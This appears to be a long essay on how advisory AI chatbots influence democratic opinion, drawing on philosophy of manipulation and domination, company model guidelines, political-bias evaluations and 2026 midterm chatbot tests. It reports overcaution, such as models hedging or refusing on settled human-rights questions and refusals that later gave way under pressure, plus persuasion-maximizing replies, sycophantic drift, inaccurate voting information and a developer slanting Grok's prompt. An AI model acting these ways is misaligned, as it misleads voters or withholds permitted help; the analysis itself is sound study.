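A company's AI may influence a vote without the company intending it to. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the question of how to judge cases in which AI misleads people but no identifiable human intention explains it. If manipulation is defined as requiring intention, these cases don't count as manipulation, however much harm they do.

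The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent, because they use a method of influence without caring whether it shows people real reasons to change their minds. Software in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments fits that description, because it sent whichever reply it predicted would shift opinion most. Suppose this software and an ordinary chatbot both tell a resident that trade grew in 14 of 20 towns. The software sent that sentence because it predicted that this would shift her opinion most, while the chatbot sent it to answer her question. On Klenk's account only the software's reply is manipulative, but she can't tell which one is by reading them. Someone would have to examine how the developers built each system.

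The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion as contentious in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) suggests that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. This condition is hard to meet in a 14-minute conversation containing 37 claims. A resident who had no time to examine the arguments hasn't been rationally persuaded in this sense, even if the arguments would have withstood scrutiny.

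Honest argument can also be morally wrong. Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that rational persuasion can be a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning there is a moral reason against it that other reasons may outweigh. They think online platforms make this wrong especially likely. For example, someone might keep offering good arguments to a person who has every right to decide alone and has asked him to stop. An AI that brought up the main street whenever a resident asked for a recipe would do much the same.

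### Could residents explain the view and revise it?

Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own reasoning. Susser and colleagues use a wider idea of autonomy, which requires that people can think through a choice and act on their conclusion, and that they can endorse their reasons as their own. Manipulation can damage both abilities, even when it leaves people better off. If someone secretly influenced a man so that he lost a lifelong bad habit overnight, he would be glad but would no longer understand his own behaviour.

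Klenk and Hancock, in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, object that a person can fall for manipulation and remain fully autonomous. They conclude that researchers have to test whether a manipulative technology reduces autonomy rather than assume it does. A person can also lose some autonomy without being manipulated. For example, a resident may accept an honest argument, forget it within a week, and remember only that the AI favoured the closure.

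To test this, researchers could visit residents a month after they used the AI and ask for one reason on each side of the question. They could then mention a new fact, such as a later study in which trade fell. An autonomous resident would reconsider, or could explain why the study didn't change her mind. A resident who remembered only the AI's conclusion would have to ask it again. The ten-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much of an opinion lasted, but not whether anyone could still explain it.

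Susser and colleagues don't expect people to reflect on every choice, only to be able to do so in principle. This standard is therefore less demanding than it can seem, given that few people could explain why a bridge is safe or how a vaccine works. A fair test would also compare the AI's users with residents who had learned about the closure from a newspaper or a neighbour. The AI might do better than either, because it can answer a resident's questions until she understands.

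An adviser could pass this test on every question and still weaken people's reasoning over the years. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who let language models form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and less capacity to reason independently. It proposes that AI systems offer several options instead of one recommendation, and that designers add steps that make people stop and think. It also argues that AI should improve how citizens reason, not influence what they conclude. No useful adviser could follow that principle literally, because better reasoning can change people's conclusions, as it may have for the 150 residents who switched. The principle makes more sense as a rule about what an adviser should aim to do than about what effects it may have.

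### Could someone steer the adviser without answering to the town?

Both of these tests concern the conversation and the person in it, whereas the philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of domination concerns who has power over that person. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. His classic example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind at any time. The slave would be free only if nobody had that power over him.

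People are dominated when someone has the power to interfere in their choices without being answerable to them. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, but not giving honest reasons. The conversations about the main street therefore don't dominate anyone. But the company behind the AI could change the AI's instructions tonight so that it no longer mentions the six towns. If residents couldn't discover, contest or reverse that change, the company has dominating power over how they form their opinions, even if it never uses it. This power belongs to people, not the software. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) likewise treats AI only as a possible means of coercion.

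The company's power over a resident is much weaker than a master's over a slave, because she can close the app. But leaving protects her only if she notices that something is wrong and has a different adviser to go to. If the models share a slant, switching between them does little to protect her. And closing the app doesn't protect her from a result that her neighbours' chatbots helped produce.

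The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer make a more general objection to Pettit. They argue that almost anyone could interfere with anyone else, so a person's freedom depends on how probable the interference is. A newspaper owner or a doctor could start lying tomorrow. Pettit can reply that a doctor who lies may lose her licence, so her patients don't depend on her goodwill. People who do depend on someone's goodwill have a reason to flatter that person and avoid causing offence.

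A councillor might feel the need to flatter an AI company if she knows that its system describes her record to thousands of voters, though an ordinary resident has no such need. She may hesitate to criticise the company, even if it has never treated a critic unfairly. This is the clearest way in which the company's power could already affect the town's decisions, even if nobody uses it.

How much this matters depends partly on how persuasive the systems are. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI which persuades better than human experts could concentrate influence among people who are already powerful, but they also think it could leave citizens better informed, depending on what it replaces. Under Pettit's theory, both can be true, because residents could be better informed than ever by a company they have no means of controlling.

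If the town owned the system, published its instructions and let residents challenge them, the AI could give exactly the same answers without domination. The domination test therefore covers who can change the answers, which the manipulation test does not, but it can't show whether the answers are good.

### Would a fair discussion have changed opinion the same way?

Another way to judge the AI's influence is to compare it with the effect of a fair procedure. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt and colleagues used deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider an issue. They found that chatbots tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls had.

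1. Ordinary opinions often rest on little information, so they are a poor measure of what people would think after careful consideration.
2. A deliberative poll shows roughly what the whole public would think if everyone had the same briefing and discussion.
3. If an adviser changes opinion in the same way, people are probably responding to reasons that they would also have accepted in a fair discussion.

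This standard has the advantage that people can apply it without first deciding whether the street should close or knowing what a company intended.

But a matching result doesn't prove that people reached it in the same way. If a fair discussion would have raised support for the closure, an AI could match it by inventing a study. The size of the change matters as well as the direction. Suppose 200 randomly chosen residents hold a deliberative poll and their average support rises from 48 to 53 out of 100. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error is

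1.96 × 20 ÷ √200 ≈ 2.8 points,

so careful discussion by the whole town would probably raise support by somewhere between 2 and 8 points. An AI that raised it by 15 would have moved people in the right direction but much too far. The poll couldn't show whether a rise of 3 points or one of 7 was closer to the ideal.

Most towns have never held such a poll, and on national issues, the facts may have changed since the last one. A company that knew which polls researchers used could train its model to match them while leaving a slant in its answers on other subjects. And if the briefing materials are unbalanced, the standard will be too.

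Henry Farrell, a political scientist, gives a deeper reason for caution in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*. He draws on Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which compares an assembly chosen to resemble the population to a map. Such an assembly can give accurate information about the population, as a good map does about the land, but that doesn't give it the right to act for the people. Nobody authorised the members of a random sample to decide for everyone else, and they don't have to answer to anyone after they go home.

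A defender of the standard can accept this, because Hewitt and colleagues use the polls as evidence about influence, which doesn't require a mandate. The polls can therefore help detect an adviser that is distorting opinion, but they can't give its owner permission to influence the town, because the 200 residents sampled can't consent for the other 9,800.

### Does knowing better give anyone a right to rule?

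In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing better than other people doesn't by itself give someone authority over them. He calls the mistaken inference the expert/boss fallacy. A dietician may know better than her neighbour what he should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to decide for him. Similarly, suppose an AI is right about the effects of street closures 90% of the time, and the average voter is right 60% of the time. It would be the same fallacy to conclude from this alone that the AI should decide which streets to close.

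Estlund accepts that some people know more than others about politics. But he argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept, and that reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Even a test of expertise that looks neutral can fail this standard. If a country gave more votes to people with degrees, critics could reasonably suspect that graduates share biases that outweigh their extra knowledge, including biases nobody has yet identified.

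Jason Brennan replies in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people also have a right to competent decisions. He argues that just as a defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence, citizens can object to the choices of voters who do the same. Estlund agrees that a legitimate procedure has to make better decisions than a coin toss, which is one reason he prefers voting to a lottery. But he thinks it doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure available if reasonable people could reject the more accurate ones.

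Estlund's argument doesn't directly apply to an adviser that claims no right to rule. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* separates the question of authority, which arises if an AI gives commands or makes claims on people, from the question of coercion, which arises if it restricts what they are free to do. The AI in the example does none of these things, and a resident who ignores it does nothing wrong. If influence itself required everyone's acceptance, teachers and doctors would need permission to give their opinions.

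The argument does apply if the council gives the AI an official role. For example, the council might require its officers to follow the AI's recommendation unless they can justify departing from it. Anyone who disputed the AI's expertise could then ask why it has this privilege and they don't.

The case is harder when 9,000 residents of a town adopt the AI's answer without thinking about it. The AI still has no authority, since each resident could reject the answer, but the answer determines the vote as surely as if the AI had authority. Estlund's theory is about claims to a right to rule, and nobody here makes such a claim. Pettit's theory fits the case better because it is about which company controls the AI, regardless of what rights that company claims.

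### Lippmann and Dewey on experts and the public

People debated how much the public should rely on experts long before AI. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that citizens respond to simplified pictures of a world too large and complicated for them to know directly. He thought better newspapers wouldn't solve this, because people lack the time and interest to follow every issue. He proposed bureaus of experts to collect facts for the officials who make decisions. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he went further, comparing the citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row and limiting the public's role mainly to supporting or replacing those in charge.

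The philosopher John Dewey admired Lippmann's analysis of the problem but rejected his solution. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that experts who lose touch with ordinary people become a class with interests of its own. He compared the expert to a shoemaker, who may know best how to repair a shoe but needs the wearer to say where it pinches. Dewey wanted experts to make their findings public so that citizens could judge those findings through better discussion.

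Each position has a well-known weakness. Lippmann's experts may not know which problems matter to people, although he tried to limit their power by separating those who investigate from those who decide. Dewey never fully explained how millions of strangers could hold the discussion he wanted. He put his hope in local communities, where people can meet and talk. The two men agreed on more than later accounts suggest. The historian Michael Schudson argues that, decades later, scholars turned their exchange into a great debate and exaggerated Lippmann's hostility to democracy.

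Lippmann wanted expert reports to go to officials because ordinary people would never have time to read them. Advisory AI systems weaken that premise, since a resident can now get a summary of twenty traffic studies in a few minutes. This brings expert knowledge to the public, as Dewey wanted, but the experts still don't learn what problems residents have unless residents also tell someone other than the AI. And 800 private conversations aren't a public discussion, because no shopkeeper hears what the parents are worried about.

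### Keeping AI out of official decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, reviewed projects that use language models to summarise public comments, combine opinions into a joint statement, stand in for individual voters or facilitate discussion. They think language models should not be used in formal decisions but can help in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, talk to each other and hold leaders to account. This view would allow the adviser in the example.

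Lazar and Manuali's main concern about formal decisions is that the losers need a reason to accept the result. Someone who loses a majority vote can see how the count works. If a language model writes a consensus statement, a second attempt might produce a different one, and nobody can inspect the steps that led to either. People with a lot at stake would also have a reason to trick the model. In *Generative Social Choice*, 84% of participants thought the statement assigned to them captured their view of abortion policy excellently or exceptionally well. Lazar and Manuali suspect that people would be harder to please if a real law depended on the statement. They also object to using AI agents as voters' representatives, because people would lose the chance to change their minds by meeting those who disagree.

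They have similar doubts about experiments in AI-supported deliberation. Participants in these experiments, like jurors, calmly discuss matters that mostly don't affect them directly, and almost any democratic method would look attractive under such conditions. A shopkeeper who may lose her business is in a very different position. This also limits what a deliberative poll among calm volunteers can show about a bitter local dispute.

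Lazar and Manuali see more promise in the informal sphere, where language models could help people find and understand government information, translate it, and filter social media in ways that discourage extremism. They thought the models of the time were not yet trustworthy enough for these roles, but that developers could train and test them to be.

But informal influence can determine a formal result. In the example, officials counted every vote correctly, and the AI still changed the outcome. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that the boundary between the two spheres is not sharp. They could also reply that the losing side can still check the count, challenge the AI's arguments in public and try to win the next vote. That reply is good if people know what the AI told their neighbours, but weaker if the conversations are private.

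They hold AI summaries to a higher standard than human ones because nobody can hold a language model accountable and because its biases spread across far more cases. Both reasons apply just as well to an AI that advises residents one at a time, which gives another ground for concern.

### Is discussion the right thing to protect?

Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han think much of this debate starts from the wrong idea of democracy. In a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which Farrell summarises in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, they argue that researchers overrate calm deliberation among randomly chosen citizens. In their view, real democracy is a contest over power and resources between groups with different interests. It stays peaceful because losers expect another chance, and because parties, unions, churches and movements keep bargaining over many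 years.

Farrell and Han take their idea of a public from Dewey, for whom a public forms when people affected by the same problem recognise it and organise to address it. Their example is the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early arguments about its algorithm, but patients and donor families won a place in them. The groups took ten years to reach a compromise that most could accept. A well-informed panel could have produced a recommendation in a weekend, but its members wouldn't have had to keep dealing with each other afterwards, as these groups did.

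An adviser that persuades residents one by one does not build such a public and may weaken an existing one. If every shopkeeper gets a good private answer about the closure, fewer may come to the meeting where they could have agreed on what to demand from the council.

Organised groups have serious faults of their own. People with money and free time find it easier to organise, while tenants and night-shift workers, whom a random sample includes, may have no association to speak for them. Strong groups can also turn against democracy, and Farrell and Han mention the civic associations of Weimar Germany that helped the Nazis to rise. They reply that citizens' assemblies can supplement parties and movements but can't replace them, because a temporary panel can't make a bargain and keep it. They want researchers to find out when organised groups support or undermine democracy, and how AI affects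 this.

They don't rule out a useful role for AI within these groups. A mediator such as the Habermas Machine might help the shopkeepers' association and the parents' group find a compromise, perhaps a weekend closure and a new bus stop. Lazar and Manuali could accept that too, provided the groups could reject the AI's draft and the town still voted on the result.

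## How should an advisory AI behave when people ask it about public questions?

On most public questions, an advisory AI should probably report the evidence on matters of fact, describe the main positions on matters of value, and leave the decision to the user. Anthropic and OpenAI ask for roughly this in their guidelines for model behavior. No policy is free of influence, because an AI that declines to answer can also affect how people vote. Chatbots also don't always behave as their companies intend. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers found that several chatbots gave wrong information about voting. Four of the five chatbots that NPR tested refused to recommend candidates but then listed some when pressed.

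### Four answers to one question

A resident who asks how to vote on the main street is asking about both facts and values. She needs to know whether the shops would lose trade and where the traffic would go, which are factual questions even if nobody knows the answers for certain. She also has to decide whether safer crossings are worth some risk to the shops, a question of value that no traffic study can settle. Here is what an AI might tell her under four different policies.

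| Policy | On traffic and trade | On what matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't advise on votes. The council's website has the full proposal." | Nothing |
| Describe the main positions | "Supporters expect more visitors. Opponents expect shops to lose trade and cars to move to the road past the school." | "Supporters put safer crossings first. Opponents think it's unfair to make shopkeepers carry the risk." |
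| Report the evidence without a verdict | "Trade grew in 14 of 20 towns that closed their main streets and fell in six. Fewer pedestrians were injured. The council forecasts 200 to 600 more cars a day past the school." | "The evidence can't tell you how much risk to the shops is worth taking." |
| Give a verdict with reasons | "Trade will probably grow overall, though some shops may lose, and the road past the school will be busier." | "I'd vote for it, because I give injuries more weight than the risk to some shops. If you don't, you may want to vote against." |

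Declining protects the resident from any slant or mistake in the AI's answer. It makes the most sense when the AI lacks current information. When people asked Claude about voting, Anthropic used to offer them a link to TurboVote, a nonpartisan website, because it didn't train its models often enough to keep up with elections.

But a resident who gets no answer may turn to a worse source. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that in February 2026 Google's AI began replacing written answers with lists of links, especially on election questions, and didn't consistently recommend official state sources. She may also miss useful help. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a study in which participants reported a closer match between their policy preferences and their chosen candidates than people who used their usual sources of election information.

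Declining to answer can also favour one side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a model becomes biased if it refuses only one side's requests. Even an evasive reply can steer people. In the paper's example, an AI is asked how much of a budget should go to schools and answers that the current share is 30%. The answer is factual, but it may sound like an endorsement.

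Describing the main positions shows the resident how her neighbours see the question and respects reasonable disagreement about values. The AI still has to decide which positions to include. If it describes only supporters and opponents, a resident who would prefer a weekend closure may never learn that this is an option. Including every view would make the answer too long to be useful.

Reporting the evidence gives the person asking more to work with and leaves the value judgement to them, but the AI still has to decide what counts as evidence. If the question is whether to remove street parking, for example, shop takings and injuries are easy to count. It is harder to measure what an elderly man loses if he can no longer park outside the pharmacy, so an answer full of numbers may leave out his loss.

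This policy could also change more votes than a plainly stated opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when told to use facts, although those models were arguing for a side. To inform the resident without overwhelming her, an AI should therefore give her a few well-sourced facts that she has time to check and tell her which are uncertain.

A verdict is the most open form of influence. If an AI says it favours the closure, a resident can allow for that lean, whereas she might not notice it in a supposedly neutral summary. The danger is that she adopts the verdict without thinking about the reasons, and so votes according to the AI's priorities instead of her own on the question of value.

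An AI can avoid part of this problem by making its verdict depend on the user's priorities. David Rand, the persuasion researcher, did something like this before a local school board election when he uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked which candidate most closely matched his views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Our resident could say that she cares most about her children's safety and ask which option fits. This works less well if she hasn't decided what she cares about, or if the AI guesses her politics and tells her what it thinks she wants to hear.

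CivicChats, a platform for discussing ballot measures, tries to help people at that earlier stage. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes its three modes. In the first, the AI answers questions about a measure evenhandedly. In the second, it argues against the user's position, and in the third, it asks what values the user's view is based on and what would change it. Users can record their position and update it as they go.

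### The argument from scale

People don't usually object when a friend tells them how he will vote. The argument from scale is that an AI should share its opinions less freely than a friend does, because it talks to far more people and its opinions therefore have a much larger effect.

Suppose 80 residents each advise ten others about the closure. Half of these 800 listeners plan to vote for it and half against, and the advice wins over one in ten of those who had planned to vote differently from their adviser. If 40 advisers support the closure and 40 oppose it, about 20 votes change in each direction and the result stays the same. Now suppose all 800 people instead ask one AI, which recommends the closure and is as persuasive as the residents. About 40 votes change, all in favor of the closure, and the margin moves by 80.

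*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document about the values and behaviour it wants its models to have, warns that if Claude nudged people toward its own views, this could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. It also suggests imagining that 1,000 people have sent the same message, because choosing how to reply is more like setting a policy than making a single decision.

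The argument is strongest for questions of value, where an AI has no better claim to be right than the residents do. It is weaker for well-established facts. If good studies consistently show that closures reduce injuries, an AI that tells 800 people this is doing what an encyclopedia does. Scale is still a reason to be careful with facts, because the AI may repeat a mistake to everyone who asks.

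The number of advisers also matters. If residents used several AIs with different leanings, their recommendations might partly cancel out, as the friends' did. Fisher and colleagues call this neutrality through diversity. They note that it didn't yet exist in 2025, because most models had a liberal bias. They add that people would need to know each system's leanings to choose between them.

### Silence and false balance also influence people

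An AI's silence also has a larger effect when more people use it. In the close vote described earlier, the closure loses if the AI declines to discuss it and wins if the AI reports the evidence and 150 residents change their minds. The company's choice of policy therefore decides the result, even though the company may not care about the main street.

Fisher and colleagues give several reasons for thinking strict political neutrality is impossible. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Taking a middle position isn't neutral either, because moderate views are political views too. In a dispute over closing a street, for example, closing it only at weekends is halfway between the two sides, but some residents would hate it. Neutrality itself also depends on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares.

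They also give technical reasons. The text and human ratings that developers use for training contain biases. Models also have some randomness built in, so a model that is balanced on average can still give a particular person a lopsided answer.

Declining to answer is arguably neutral when the AI is one source among many, since it leaves the vote as it would have been without the AI. This argument is weaker once residents have cancelled the local newspaper because they can ask a chatbot. If the chatbot then declines to answer, they would know less than if it had never existed.

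Even if strict neutrality is impossible, some answers are more neutral than others, a point Fisher and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz. If trade grew in 14 of 20 towns, an AI that links to the results from all 20 steers people less than one that mentions only the 14.

Equal treatment can mislead people too. Trade grew in more than twice as many towns as it fell in, but if an AI gives one paragraph to the claim that closures help trade and another to the claim that they hurt it, a resident may conclude that the evidence is evenly split. Like the adviser in Morris's model, a company may still prefer such an answer to avoid looking biased.

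AI systems can also give false balance on questions where there is broad moral agreement. Fisher and colleagues asked several models about statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and expected direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, presented several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question another 17%. GPT-4o answered directly 65% of the time. These models are old, and the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the answers, but the result shows how caution about politics can spread to questions most people don't consider controversial.

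### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic's default for political questions combines the middle two policies. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information, use neutral terms, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and generally avoid volunteering political opinions. It asks Claude to give multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", so Claude doesn't need to invent a second side to a settled question.

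Anthropic also counts selective emphasis as a form of deception, so Claude shouldn't mention the 14 towns and hide the other six. It condemns "epistemic cowardice", or giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. Claude can keep an opinion to itself without breaking this rule. It could decline to tell the resident how it would vote, but it shouldn't tell her that the evidence is mixed if the evidence is clear.

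Anthropic wants Claude to encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. It accepts some dependence on AI, since people already rely on doctors and encyclopedias without checking everything. Anthropic considers such reliance healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust depends on how reliable it is. The second condition is hard for a chatbot to meet by itself, because users can rarely tell which of its answers are wrong.

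Critics have found gaps in Claude's constitution. Shany asks, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to researchers investigating the company or to users comparing Claude with its competitors. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help people, but a user can't easily tell whether Claude follows this rule.

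Anthropic also compares Claude's reticence about politics to that of professionals who deal with the public. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* objects to such comparisons because a professional can lose her licence for bad advice and Claude has no licence. This is a fair objection to giving an AI a professional's discretion, but a weaker one to reticence, which reduces the number of judgements users have to take on trust.

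OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares OpenAI's models to "a high-integrity human assistant" that helps people make their own best decisions. It says the models should be objective by default and avoid steering users to serve an agenda. According to the commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, users can change this default, but a separate rule forbids the models from helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

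The first version of the Model Spec included a simpler default, listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* as "Don't try to change anyone's mind". Taken literally, this would stop ChatGPT from correcting a resident who wrongly believes that no buses use the main street. A rule against steering people to serve an agenda allows such corrections. But it is harder for outsiders to enforce, because they can see an answer and not its purpose.

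OpenAI is also wary of imposing its own idea of the public good. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI trained models to use that idea to decide which instructions to obey, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This concern resembles the argument from scale, but it is about the company's influence rather than the model's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both added policies for the 2026 elections. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, repeats that ChatGPT should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people. OpenAI bans political advertisements on its platform and prohibits using its products for large-scale campaign messaging. ChatGPT now gives voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026)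 describes a banner that sends voters to TurboVote, which Democracy Works runs. It also describes instructions on political neutrality that Claude receives in every conversation on its website.

Other companies committed to less. NPR reports that Google published a policy focused on reliable information and preventing abuse. Microsoft and SpaceX, which now makes Grok, published no policy, and Meta's midterm policy doesn't mention its chatbot. Some of the political pressure on these companies concerned fake content rather than advice. *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) describes a letter in which Senator Mark Warner urged them to prevent deceptive election material.

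Companies can allow exceptions to their defaults and rewrite the documents later. Anthropic lets businesses that build products on Claude turn off balanced perspectives, for example in an app for debate practice.

### How developers measure even-handedness

Anthropic tests even-handedness by giving a model pairs of requests from opposing political sides. For example, one request might be for a persuasive letter in favour of the main street closure, and the other for a persuasive letter against it. A second model compares the answers. If the first letter has three detailed paragraphs and the second has a few bullet points, the pair gets a low score. Anthropic separately measures how often the answers acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses to help.

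Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for six models on 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In April 2026, Anthropic reported similar scores for two newer models, 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

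Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, which is probably not a serious flaw. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because Anthropic tested the Claude models with their system prompt and GPT-5 without one, and it found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

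A high score also doesn't show that a model is accurate, because two letters full of invented statistics could be equally detailed and helpful. An accurate model might even score lower when the evidence is stronger on one side, because the grader looks for evidence of similar strength in both letters.

A sycophantic AI could do well too, because it would help supporters and opponents of the closure equally. The separate measure of how often a model acknowledges opposing views might detect this, but even the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.1, did so in only 46% of its answers.

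The average can hide problems with particular topics. A model that was perfectly even-handed on 142 of the 150 topics and completely one-sided on the other eight would score

142 ÷ 150 ≈ 95%.

The 95% would not be very reassuring if one of those eight topics were immigration in an election year. Anthropic acknowledges that it weighted every pair equally, regardless of which topics mattered most to the public. It also focused on American politics and looked at only one reply at a time. A model that starts balanced might drift toward the user's opinion over a longer conversation, as Elbouanani and colleagues found with simulated users.

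The paired requests also show little about how the AI answers plain questions. Most people will ask whether street closures hurt shops, not for the case for or against closing a street. The AI will give one answer, and there will be no answer for the other side to compare it to.

The most important gap is that the test has no human participants, so it can't show whether people who use an even-handed AI for a year become better at explaining both sides or stop forming opinions without it. Hewitt and colleagues measured changes in people's opinions, but only after one conversation. Researchers could study longer-term effects by randomly assigning people an assistant that either describes the main positions or reports the evidence, then following both groups for months.

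### What chatbots did before the midterms

Balanced advice is of little use to someone who misses the voter registration deadline. Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that voters ask. NPR reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline.

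The risk of getting wrong or outdated information depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave such information one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When researchers asked Claude how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, it gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's score of 95% for even-handedness, because a wrong deadline misleads both sides equally. Anthropic had also found that its models searched the web more than 90% of the time when asked about the midterms, but a model that searches can still rely on an outdated page or misread a good one.

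Anthropic disputed the test. Its spokesperson told NPR that the researchers had collected some of the answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. This is plausible, since Anthropic has described its election banner and neutrality instructions as features of Claude's own website. The researchers replied that they had compared answers from the API and the website and found similar results, but they did the comparison internally, so outsiders can't easily judge it.

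Both may be partly right. A banner that links to TurboVote could protect a voter even if the answer beneath it is wrong, and a test that scores only the text would miss this. But many people use Claude through products that other companies built with the API. If those products lack the safeguards, errors found through the API matter to their users, even if Anthropic's website has the safeguards.

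The quality of sources was also a problem. When the researchers asked about attacks that candidates had made on their opponents, the chatbots tended to cite less trustworthy websites. When asked who was winning, all of them commonly cited prediction markets, where people bet on the result. An AI that only reports the evidence can therefore still mislead people if it picks poor evidence. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* adds that chatbots now avoid some of earlier models' obvious mistakes but still give voters a less complete picture than state and local sources.

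NPR tested whether chatbots would recommend candidates. It gave the same prompts to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Meta AI and Gemini while posing as three New York voters, a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five chatbots declined at first, and Grok said it "can't and won't" tell anyone whom to vote for. NPR then wrote that the voter was in a hurry and, for the liberal, asked for a quick list of the most left-leaning candidates, particularly on abortion. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates who matched the voter's stated politics.

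Tim Chambers of Dewey Square Group calls these "leaky refusals". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told NPR that a chatbot should explain where candidates stand but shouldn't recommend any of them.

However, it isn't clear that the lists broke the companies' own rules. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, and these voters had asked. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be objective by default but leaves the user in control. Identifying the candidate furthest left on abortion is also closer to a factual judgment than a value judgment, and Claude told the user it had chosen the names on that basis. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative, so they would probably have passed a test that compares how they treat each side.

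The first refusals may therefore have been the more misleading part, because they implied a firm rule that the AI dropped as soon as the voter claimed to be busy. A less persistent voter would have left with less help. The AI would have been more honest if it had offered from the start to match candidates to the voter's priorities, with a short reason and a source for each name. It could also have asked what else she cared about, since someone who chooses a state comptroller by his views on abortion may learn nothing about how he would manage the state's money.

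## Who can check an influence that nobody formally granted?

For now, the main check on an advisory AI is the company that runs it. European regulators will gain stronger powers over ChatGPT in January 2027, while American rules on political neutrality cover only the systems the federal government buys. Outside researchers have detected unannounced changes in what chatbots will discuss, but they usually can't show who made a change or why. Some proposals would subject advisory AIs to a few of the requirements of public office, such as published reasons and regular review, without letting a government choose the opinions they express.

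### What a mayor has and an adviser lacks

Voters elected the town's mayor for four years, and the law lists what she may decide. If she closes the main street, she has to give reasons, residents can challenge the decision in court, and voters can replace her at the next election. The AI that 800 residents consult about the street has no mandate and no term. The company behind it doesn't have to explain a change in its answers, and residents can't vote to remove the AI.

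Newspapers and doctors also influence people without a mandate, but outsiders can check them more easily than they can check advisory AI systems. Libraries keep back issues of newspapers, and patients can complain to the body that licenses doctors.

An adviser's influence can also continue after people stop using it. If a new mayor reopens the street, the cars come back the same day, but opinions can take longer to change back. Suppose residents stop using the AI after it has raised the town's average support for the closure from 40 to 44. If they then only average one another's opinions, the average stays at 44. If each of them also gives a weight of 0.08 to her own first opinion, the 4-point gap shrinks by 8% a round and takes about eight rounds to halve. A council that stopped consulting the AI would also still have the plans it had drafted with the AI's help.

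### How xAI changed Grok

A developer has the most direct control over an adviser's answers. In 2025, xAI repeatedly changed Grok's system prompt, sometimes after Elon Musk complained about an answer. The sequence of events below comes from two articles in The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) and *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

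| 2025 | Change to the prompt | What Grok wrote |
|---|---|---|
| February | Shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being named as sources of misinformation | Softer answers about both men |
| 14 May | An employee added a passage on "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory | Replies about it to people who had asked about baseball or a photo of a dog |
| By 6 July | Told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers | That the left had been linked to more violent incidents since 2016, a question it had avoided in May |
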